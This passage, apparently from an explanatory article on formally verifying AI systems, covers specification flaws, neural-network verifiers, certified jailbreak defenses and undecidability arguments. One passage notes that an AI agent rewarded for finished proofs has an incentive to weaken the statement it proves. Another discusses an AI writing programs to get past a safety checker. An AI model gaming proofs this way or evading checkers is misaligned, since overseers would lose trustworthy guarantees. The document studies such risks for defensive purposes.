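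Another condition is meant to make the AI respect clear human preferences, but it appears to have p and q swapped. As written, if people prefer q to everything that they prefer p to, then the AI must rank p at least as high as q. If q is "pay the refund that is owed" and p is "refuse it", an AI that counts as aligned must rank refusing at least as high as paying, even when people consistently prefer paying. Li's English explanation has the letters in the right order.

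A later part of the code defines a set of training data as having "sufficient coverage" if it is not empty, which a comment calls a simplification. The claim that reward learning then produces rational preferences is an axiom, so Lean does not require a proof of it.

These faults don't affect the classic theorem. But Li says the safety condition establishes "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes", and a reader who trusted the names would have no reason to doubt this claim.

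### Ways to check a specification

Human review works best when there is little to read. Lean users can use a tool called Comparator to separate the statement from the proof. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a "challenge" file, a "solution" file and a list of permitted axioms. The reviewer then needs to study only the challenge, which contains the statement, and the definitions it depends on. But even a short statement can be flawed. Li's safety condition takes up two lines and looks reasonable, but trying q = p reveals a problem.

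Testing a specification on particular cases makes such mistakes easier to notice. *VerusEval* (2026) evaluates AI-written specifications for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, by checking whether they accept a correct output for a valid input, reject a wrong output for a valid input, and reject an invalid input. The engineer's first sorting specification would fail the second test because it would accept an empty output for the input 3, 1, 2. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a finding that running specifications on cases catches errors that AI judges miss. Tolmach and Klaus report that such judges missed a quarter of the failures in a study of Verus specifications.

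Testers can also use whole programs with known bugs, as DeepMind's researchers did with Signal's code. When a buggy program satisfies a specification, *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) classifies the specification as "weak" if it is too loose to expose the bug, and as "misled" if it follows the faulty code. For example, if a typo in the program let the refund agent pay up to 1,000 dollars, an AI that wrote the specification from that code might well set the cap at 1,000.

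The mathematical model of a program needs similar checks. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the original research paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Running the model and the program on the same random inputs and comparing the results would expose many such differences.

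These tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. An author who has never considered two refund requests from the same day won't write a test for them.

A second author might think of a case the first missed, so it helps to have two people write the specification separately. For a sorting program, one might require the output to be an ordered rearrangement of the input, while the other requires the output to have the input's length and its k-th number to be the k-th smallest in the input, for every k. If the two specifications are equivalent, a proof can confirm it, and if they aren't, a counterexample shows a case where they differ. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right than disagreement is that one is wrong, because both authors may have overlooked the same thing. Two AI models with similar training data are probably more likely to do so than two people with different backgrounds.

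Another method is to try to prove consequences that should follow from the specification. A sorted list should be as long as the original, but this can't be proved from the engineer's first attempt, because an empty list also satisfies it. Similarly, an aligned AI should never prefer certain catastrophe to a harmless outcome, and an attempt to prove that from Li's definition would fail at once. One can also try to prove that a theorem's assumptions can all be true together, which would have exposed the problem with 3ˣ = 5.

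Axiom's proof of the classification of the finite simple groups was good evidence that its definitions were correct, because the theorem is a complete list. A mistake in the definition of one group would probably leave a gap in the list, making the statement false and impossible to prove. A mistake in a safety specification often makes the statement easier to prove, because leaving out a requirement weakens it. Tolmach and Klaus note that an AI agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement. If the proof about wrongful refusals is surprisingly easy, the shop should recheck its definition.

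## Claims about the inputs and outputs of a neural network

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function f. It takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photo, and returns another list of numbers, f(x). Most formal claims about networks have the same form:

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y

X is a set of inputs, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. The shop's refund cap fits this form, with Y as all amounts up to 100 dollars. But the shop can enforce the cap without a proof about the network, by adding a line of ordinary code that reduces any larger amount to 100 dollars and proving that the line works. A proof about the network is needed when no simple program can recognise a bad output, as with wrongful refusals.

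*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) names local robustness as the most widely studied claim of this form. It matters because changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label. A network that correctly labels a photo x₀ "pedestrian" is locally robust at x₀ if it gives the same label to every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of x₀ by at most ε, a small fixed number. A proof of this covers far more images than anyone could test, but they all look almost exactly like x₀, and a different photo needs its own proof.

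### How a verifier bounds an output

Many networks are built from a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. Here is a very small ReLU network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The network computes the distance between its inputs, so its output is never more than 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove the weaker claim that the output is at most 1.5.

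The cheapest method, interval bounds, works out a range for each quantity in turn:

- x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie between −1 and 1.
- Each ReLU therefore outputs a number between 0 and 1.
- The sum lies between 0 and 2.

This doesn't prove the claim, because 2 is more than 1.5. The method treats the two ReLUs as if they were independent, although they can never both output 1. Such errors build up in deeper networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced a more precise method with interval bounds for parts of a network, the final bounds changed by less than 6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

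Case splitting removes the error. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the same argument works with the inputs swapped. These cases cover every input, so the output is at most 1, which proves the claim. But each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases. With 300 such ReLUs there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

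Linear relaxation avoids splitting by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Using this for both ReLUs gives

f(x₁, x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, because the lines keep track of how each ReLU depends on them. This proves the claim without any splitting.

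Straight-line bounds can also be too loose. If both inputs are 0, the true output is 0, but the bound is still 1. Linear relaxation alone therefore can't prove the true claim that the output is at most x₁ + x₂. Splitting can. If x₁ is at least x₂, the output is x₁ − x₂, which can't be more than x₁ + x₂.

Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound, so they never certify a false claim, but they sometimes return "unknown". Adding case splitting makes a verifier complete, meaning it always reaches an answer given enough time. Most leading verifiers start with linear bounds and split cases only where those bounds are too loose.

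### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used their verifier, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system had 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, such as "turn left" or "clear of conflict". The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One claim they checked was that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score.

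ACAS Xu was unusually well suited to formal verification. Its inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can describe a dangerous situation by giving a range for each. Still, some of the proofs took days, and others did not finish.

The same networks are now a routine test in a yearly competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu claims within a limit of about two minutes per claim. The tools proved 139 claims and found counterexamples to the other 47.

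The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.) The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 of them and refuted 1,182. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Claims | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
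| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Aircraft taxiing controllers | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

How hard a claim is to settle depends on more than the size of the network. Some of the claims about VGGNet-16 allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain more kinds of operations that a verifier has to approximate, and the people who set the claims about them had removed any that a simple verifier could prove.

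The 94 per cent figure therefore measures how well the tools do on problems chosen for a competition, where each set of claims has to fit into a few hours of computing, and does not estimate how many useful claims about deployed networks someone could prove.

More robust networks also tend to be less accurate. One image classifier in the competition, trained to make proofs easier, labelled 83.5 per cent of test photos correctly, and a verifier could prove that it would still label 66 per cent correctly if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, these figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

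AI has made verifiers much easier to build. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the tool that came second, in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 claims.

The verifiers can contain bugs, however. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool Act reported proofs of all 200 claims, compared with the winner's 123, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. A false report of a proof would be hard to expose there because the people who set the claims had removed most of those with a findable counterexample. A separate program can check a Lean proof, but the competition doesn't yet require tools to produce independently checkable proofs. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

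### Certificates for language models

Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. Their own certificates cover one layer at a time, mainly in GPT-2, a 2019 model far smaller than today's leading ones.

Researchers often study a language model by training a simpler network to imitate one of its layers, because they can label the simpler network's parts with meanings such as "pathogen". Ladner and Althoff bound the imitation's error with the claim that, for every input x in a set X, each number in the imitation's output differs from the corresponding number in the original layer's output by at most δ. To construct X, they ran rephrased versions of a sentence through the model, recorded the numbers that reached the layer, and took a region containing them all. They proved a bound below 1 for an early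 layer of GPT-2, which is about as large as the changes that rephrasing causes in the model itself. The errors were larger in later layers. Retraining one imitation with verification in mind reduced its bound by about 90 per cent.

Proofs about individual layers could in principle be combined into a proof about the whole model, but only if every output of one layer fell inside the region certified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the certified region is still about five times too small.

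*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers all of GPT-2's 124 million parameters at once. For each certified input, the claim is that the model's top choice among 50,257 possible next tokens stays the same when the numbers that represent the input text shift slightly. The method multiplies an error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, it certified 40 per cent of 50 test inputs at one size of shift, and tests found no false certificates. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 per cent, but tests exposed false certificates. If 2 was chosen only because no errors then appeared, these certificates rest on testing and are not proofs in the usual sense.

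Another approach needs no analysis of the model's insides. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The defense uses the model's answers to many copies of a prompt, each with random parts deleted, instead of relying on a single answer.

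A simplified calculation shows why this can give a guarantee. Suppose a harmful prompt has 100 tokens, each copy keeps 10 of them at random, and the model refuses 95 per cent of the copies. An attacker then changes 3 tokens. About 73 per cent of the copies contain none of the changed tokens, so the attacker can affect at most 27 per cent. The model must still refuse at least 68 per cent of the copies, which is a majority. (Someone would have to estimate the 95 per cent from a sample, because there are trillions of possible copies.)

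In tests on Llama 3, the method reduced the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent. But the certificate covers only prompts that differ from a given prompt in a limited number of places, so it does not cover an attacker's request for the same thing in entirely different words.

### How hard verification is in the worst case

The explosion of cases reflects the difficulty of the problem as well as the limits of current tools. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore be adapted to quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution, including many logic puzzles. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

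Some logic puzzles can be rewritten as questions about a network's output. Say a puzzle asks for values of a, b and c, each 0 or 1, that meet a list of conditions such as "a or c is 1, or b is 0". The quantity ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 if the values break this condition and 0 if they meet it. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also includes the term x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A network that adds up all these terms outputs 0 exactly when its input solves the puzzle, so proving that the output is always above 0 is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. The 2026 competition included 100 networks based on this idea, with up to 100 variables, and four tools got all of them right.

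*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a stronger result for transformers that read a string of symbols and either accept or reject it. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one string is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two such transformers accept the same strings. Many safety claims could be stated as the claim that a transformer accepts no string, where "accept" stands for some forbidden output. Under standard assumptions, any algorithm for either problem must sometimes take doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a transformer of size n.

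This is because a small transformer can count to enormous numbers, so the shortest string it accepts may be enormously long, and a search through short strings would miss it.

The exact scope of the theorem matters:

- It concerns "unique hard attention", in which each position in the text draws information from only one other position, the one with the highest score. Ordinary language models blend information from many positions. The paper cites earlier work that connects the two kinds when numbers have a fixed number of digits.
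- The hardness holds even if all the weights are whole numbers of limited size, so it doesn't depend on unrealistic precision.
- The strings can have any length. Real models have a maximum input length, and a counterexample too long to fit does no harm. With a realistic limit, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the model on it, which puts the problem back in NP.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses both hardness results to argue against general guarantees of alignment, but he accepts that they are worst-case results and don't make every restricted system hard to verify. The competition supports this. The hardness results do rule out a verifier that is fast on every network, and for programs in general they rule out even a slow verifier that always answers correctly.

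### Compact proofs

Understanding how a particular network works can make a proof about it much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 tiny transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Instead of a claim about every input, they proved a lower bound on average performance:

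average score of the model over a distribution of inputs ≥ b

A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored 0, and all input sequences were equally likely, so b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Each proof consists of a general theorem that a certain calculation on a model's weights never gives more than the model's true accuracy, and a record of that calculation for the specific model. The length of the record is roughly the length of the proof.

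The longest proof simply runs the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences. To find shorter ones, Gross and colleagues studied how the models work. They found that a model pays much more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore check only sequences with at most three different numbers, assume that order has the worst possible effect, and infer from these cases how the model behaves on the rest. Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation and check even less:

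| Proof | Calculation steps | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The next makes it only 16 times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by another 25 points. These drops occur because the explanation doesn't cover everything in the model. The rest looks like noise, and the proof has to assume that this noise reduces accuracy as much as possible. The bounds tended to be tighter where the explanation matched the model more closely.

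*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give a short proof and a tight bound. The paper also cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

The models had only one layer. In a deeper model, worst-case errors from each layer would feed into the next and could quickly make the bound too loose to be useful, even if the real errors were small. Gross and colleagues regard this as a key obstacle, and some researchers prefer heuristic estimates to such proofs. Language models have too many possible inputs to run them all. Even GPT-2 has about 4 × 10³⁷ possible inputs of eight tokens.

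An average can also hide the most important failures. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3 per cent allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million sequences, and the theorem doesn't identify them. That may be acceptable if inputs are random, but an attacker would look for the sequences that produce wrong answers.

### The relevance gap

The relevance gap is the difference between the property somebody proved and the safety property people wanted. For neural networks, it usually comes from X and Y.

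A carmaker might want to prove that its network outputs "pedestrian" for every image of a pedestrian, but nobody can formally define that set of images. A formula that identified exactly those images would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead of the network. The carmaker has to state the theorem about a set it can define, such as all images within ε of 200 photos, which may not include an image of a person in a wheelchair at dusk.

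A single claim can involve several stand-ins, as the sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition show. One classifier is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Ideally, X would contain every way of asking this. To approximate that set, the designers took a sentence, generated variants with typos, changed words and rephrasings, and used a language model to turn each variant into 30 numbers. They then defined X as the smallest box that contains all these points.

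The box probably leaves out many phrasings that the designers didn't generate, so a proof doesn't cover them. It also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. The proofs concern only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters and don't check the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers.

Requests with harmful intent are even harder to define. A pharmacist and a poisoner can send exactly the same question about a lethal dose, so no set X of inputs to the network, however complicated, can contain one request and leave out the other.

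Seshia and colleagues reply in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that it may be possible to define what a whole system must do even when nobody can define what one of its components must do. "Image of a pedestrian" has no formal definition, but "the car stays at least two metres from any person while it is moving" needs only positions and speeds, so an engineer can state that requirement without defining the network's task.

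This solves the problem of stating the requirement, but a proof still has to connect the positions of people to the pixels that reach the network. In Jackson's terms, that connection belongs to W, the assumptions about the world. Designers supplied such a connection for the aircraft taxiing controllers in the competition, which steer using camera images. They joined the controller to a second network that generates these images. The combined network takes four numbers as input: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Verifiers can then prove that the steering stays close to a simple formula, which engineers can use to reason about the aircraft's path.

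X is now easy to define, and verifiers settled all 60 claims. But the proofs cover only scenes that the image-drawing network can produce. If it never draws snow on the runway, the proofs don't apply to snowy runways. The relevance gap remains, but it is now between generated and real images, which is an improvement because engineers can compare the two.

The same approach can help with the refund agent. "Wrongful refusal" is hard to define as a set of messages and replies, but the shop could require that whenever the warehouse records a return within 30 days, the customer gets a refund within five days. Every term in this rule refers to the shop's own records, and an ordinary program could enforce it whatever the network outputs. The rule wouldn't help a customer whose parcel arrived broken if the only evidence is her description of the damage.

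The reply works best when the desired property depends on things people can define and measure somewhere in the system. Widening the system brings in the person asking about a lethal dose, but a specification would still need a term for that person's intentions.

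## What undecidability and impossibility theorems rule out

Given enough time, a complete verifier always reaches an answer about a ReLU network, but no such verifier can exist for computer programs in general. Several recent papers use this fact to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. The fact is proven, but some of the papers' conclusions go well beyond it.

### Rice's theorem

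In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose such a program, D, existed. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program p and uses D to find out whether p stops when given its own text. G runs forever if D answers "stops", and stops if D answers "runs forever". So when G is given its own text, D's answer about G is wrong.

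In 1953 H. G. Rice extended this result from stopping to almost everything else about a program's behaviour. A property is behavioural if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. "Never outputs a refund above 100 dollars" is behavioural, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is as follows:

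For every nontrivial behavioural property P, no procedure correctly decides, for every program, whether the program has P.

The proof shows that a procedure for deciding P would also solve Turing's problem. Consider a program that runs forever on every input and never outputs anything, and suppose that it lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works for the property of lacking P.) Because P is nontrivial, some program Q has it. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, build a new program N that does the following with its own input y:

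1. Run M on w.
2. If M stops, run Q on y and return the result.

If M stops on w, N behaves exactly like Q, so it has P. If M never stops on w, N never outputs anything, so it lacks P. A procedure that could decide whether N has P would therefore also decide whether M stops on w.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies Rice's theorem to AI. The paper assumes a "judge function" that takes a system's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Producing only outputs that pass the judge is a nontrivial behavioural property, so no procedure can decide, for every AI system, whether the system has it.

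Rice's theorem has the form "for every procedure, there is a program on which it fails". People easily misread it as "there is a program on which every procedure fails". No such program exists, because for any single program, either the procedure that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" is correct. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a particular program lacks a safety proof, and it doesn't conflict with the proofs about seL4 and Signal's code.

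Some properties can be proved even of a system that can run any program. The seL4 operating system kernel, for example, can run unpredictable programs, and the proof that programs can't change memory without permission covers all of them. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems by Turing and Gödel to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably, but that unpredictability would not rule out proofs of this kind.

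Rice's theorem also requires a property to be defined first, so it doesn't apply to "aligned" until that word stands for a definite set of behaviours. The theorem limits what people can prove without limiting what they can state.

### Rules that no finite record can settle

An undecidable property can have a very short formal statement. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who reads AI-written programs and decides which may run. The simplest of the three rules is that a program must never perform a certain forbidden operation. Formally, for every step t, the program has not performed the operation by step t.

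He asks which verdicts a gatekeeper could always back with finite evidence that a machine can check:

| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program breaks the first rule, the number of the step where it does so is the evidence, and anyone can check it by running the program that far. But a program that has behaved well for a million steps may still misbehave on the next one. Under the second rule, even a leak can be impossible to confirm. If the program's output is shorter with one secret than with another, the program may have stopped, or it may only be slower with that secret.

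One example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem, is true. It passed a test covering every even number up to about two million, but nobody can certify it as safe without proving the conjecture.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given checker will fail to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the checker is sound, no such certificate exists, because the program would find it and perform the forbidden operation. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the checker. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification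 via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a related result, that no fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases can be arbitrarily complex.

Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent of those he could classify were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps was enough to detect all the unsafe ones. An AI trying to get past a checker would not write programs at random, but a sound checker would still never certify an unsafe program. Its only errors would be rejecting some safe ones.

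### Safety as never making a false claim

The program that searches for its own certificate has a curious feature: anyone who knows that the checker is sound can prove the program safe, although the checker can't. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, turn a similar construction into a theorem about AI. They use three definitions:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may always answer "don't know".
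- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if, whenever a human can provably solve a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

"Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence" proves that no AI system can be safe (it never makes a false claim), trusted (people assume it is safe) and generally intelligent (it always matches or exceeds human ability) all at once. In the simplest version of the proof, a program runs the system on the program's own text. If the system answers that the program stops, the program runs forever. Otherwise the program stops at once. A safe system can't answer that the program stops, because that would make the answer false, so the program does stop. People who trust the system can prove this by the same reasoning, but the system can't give the correct answer, so it fails to match human ability on this question.

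The proof is correct, but its definitions are far from the usual meanings of the words. A refund agent that turned away every customer without making a false claim would count as safe, and so would a system that gave a poisoner accurate advice. The later version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026), replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which is clearer. It also extends the theorem to judging whether other programs enter specified harmful states.

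"Human-level" is a very demanding condition here because a system fails it by missing a single problem. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would still fail if it answered "don't know" about this one program. A reliable human expert would fail in the same way if a program could consult her and then do the opposite of what she predicted. Developers could tell the system the missing fact, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that somebody could then write a new program aimed at the updated system. They acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that looser definitions may be good enough in practice. The theorem does not imply that a very capable system must be dangerous, or even that it must often be wrong.

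### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) defines an alignment property as any nontrivial behavioural property. For fixed systems, Rice's theorem therefore rules out a general procedure for deciding which systems have it. In response to the objection that real computers are finite, he cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite machines. But he grants that any one finite machine can be checked in principle, and a developer needs a proof only about the machine she intends to use.

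His main new theorem is about self-modification, which he represents as an update rule that turns any program into a new one. He proves that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. He assumes that the update makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program with no output at all counts as unsafe both before and after the update.

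From this he infers that even if a program is known to be safe, no procedure can tell in advance whether its next version will be safe. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. The property in the example is "stops on every input", and the update makes a program run forever on every input except 0, so no updated program has the property. A program's status therefore stays the same exactly if it lacked the property to begin with, which no procedure can decide in general. But if a program is known to have the property, we already know that its next version won't.

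Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. This doesn't follow either. Suppose an updater installs a new version only if a sound checker accepts a proof that the version is safe. If the first version is safe, so is every later one, and the system can keep changing forever. The system would have to be unable to alter the updater or the checker, and it would miss any improvement whose safety it couldn't prove. He concedes that systems with restricted updates can escape his theorem by giving up some self-improvement, but his conclusion omits this exception.

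### Whether safe systems are vanishingly rare

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) defines a system as perfectly safe if its harm score is zero on every input. One of the paper's theorems is that checking whether a system meets this definition is coNP-complete, similar to the hardness result for ReLU networks. Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". But a system that is hard to check may still be safe, so this conclusion also depends on the paper's other arguments, which are meant to show that training will almost never find a safe system.

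According to a theorem by Yao, robustly safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have "measure zero", which means that a randomly chosen setting would have zero probability of being safe. A network with a single weight w is a counterexample. If it pays a refund of w × x dollars for any input x between 0 and 1, every w from 0 to 100 keeps the refund within a shop's $100 cap. The safe settings therefore include a whole interval, which has nonzero measure. Yao's proof relies on the fact that a small change in the weights can reduce a network's safety margin, but a small change can't use up a large margin. For example, changing w from 50 to 51 still keeps every refund within the cap.

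Another argument counts the possible functions from inputs to outputs and assumes that exactly one is safe, but this doesn't show that a safe function is hard to find. With four possible inputs and two possible outputs there are 16 functions, and each additional input doubles the number. A huge number of different functions can satisfy a safety requirement such as a refund cap. Even if only one function were safe, it could still be easy to find, just as programmers can easily write the one function that correctly adds two numbers.

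### Designing systems to be verifiable

The most practical reply to these theorems is that nobody has to verify arbitrary programs. Melo and colleagues argue that developers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, instead of training a system and then trying to verify it. One simple design runs the judge function on every output and replaces any output that fails with a harmless default. The line of code that reduces a large refund to 100 dollars works this way.

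This design needs a model that always stops, because the judge can't evaluate an output that never arrives. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops. An agent that runs a model in a loop may never stop, but a limit on the number of steps fixes this. Melo and colleagues also suggest a reward that falls as running time grows, though that guarantees a stop only if the system maximises the reward.

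A guarantee that a program stops does not make its other properties decidable, so they go too far in suggesting that it does. For example, a program could take a number y, run another program M on a fixed input w for y steps, and output something harmful if M has stopped by then. It stops on every input, but a general method for deciding whether such programs ever output anything harmful would solve the halting problem. The question becomes decidable if the inputs also have a maximum size, as a language model's do. With inputs of L bits, there are 2ᴸ cases to check, which usually can't be done in any realistic amount of time.

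Pérez-Acle proves that putting a time limit on programs doesn't make them fast to check. For every checker that is always right, he constructs a program that takes about as long to check as it would to run up to the limit. A fast checker must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

It is often acceptable for a gatekeeper to reject some safe programs, provided it admits the programs people need and keeps out everything forbidden. One simple rule rejects any program that contains the forbidden instruction, even if the program could never reach it. Pérez-Acle tested this rule on all machines of a very simple kind. It never admitted an unsafe machine, and it admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five.

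The Linux kernel's checker for small programs works on the same principle, and programmers can rewrite a rejected program until it passes. Keel's certificates give them more freedom because they can supply the proof themselves. A trained network is harder to adapt, since nobody chooses its weights one by one. Developers can still choose an architecture that is easier to verify, or put the guarantee into the code around the network. Either way, they need a judge function, and Melo and colleagues consider defining one the main practical difficulty.

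### Whether every safe system has a safety proof

Steve Omohundro, who with Max Tegmark proposed provable contracts, has argued that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety must exist. He relies on Gödel's 1929 completeness theorem, which applies to first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics. Under the theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms exactly when it is true in every model of those axioms, meaning every structure in which all the axioms are true.

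The argument fails because "true in every model" is a stronger condition than "true of the real system". The program that searches for a certificate of its own safety is an example when the certificates are proofs from Peano's axioms, the usual axioms for the natural numbers. If those axioms are sound, the program never finds a proof and never performs the forbidden operation, so it is safe even though the axioms can't prove it.

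By the completeness theorem, there must then be a model of the axioms in which the program does perform the operation. Such models exist because Peano's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of structures with extra "numbers" larger than all of these. In this model, the program performs the operation at a step with one of these extra numbers, which no real computer will ever reach. A stronger set of axioms can prove the program safe, but there is a similar program that the stronger set can't prove safe. This is an instance of Gödel's *incompleteness* theorem of 1931, which states that no consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, and that includes basic arithmetic, settles every arithmetical question.

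Omohundro's claim holds for a deterministic program with a fixed input and a time limit. If the program performs no forbidden operation before the limit, a complete record of its run proves this. But the record may be far too long to produce or check, and the completeness theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof. Omohundro accepts that proofs about complex systems can be long, so he also recommends designing systems for verification.

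The completeness theorem also implies that if R in Jackson's formula, W, S ⊢ R, has no proof from the assumptions W and the specification S, then some model makes W and S true and R false. That model may contain only impossible extra numbers, but it may also describe something that could really happen, such as a lift with worn brakes, which W allows because it doesn't mention the stopping distance. In that case the engineer has to add the missing assumption to W.

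## Claims about outcomes in the world

The assumptions in Jackson's lift example fit into four lines, because few things in a lift shaft matter besides the motor, the car and the sensors. The refund agent's claim (c), that the probability of a customer losing money is below a stated bound, depends on the payment service, the banks and the customers.

The refund cap is a claim about inputs and outputs, so the network alone determines whether it is true. A claim about outcomes also depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose the agent outputs "pay 40 dollars to account 1234". The customer gets her money if the account is open, but may not if it closed last week. The output is the same in both cases, so no condition on outputs can distinguish them. A proof of claim (c) therefore needs a world model, which gives the possible next states of the world, and usually their probabilities, for each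 current state and output.

### The three components

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee:

- The *world model* should cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable and how much risk people will tolerate, ideally after public deliberation.
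- The *verifier* supplies a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

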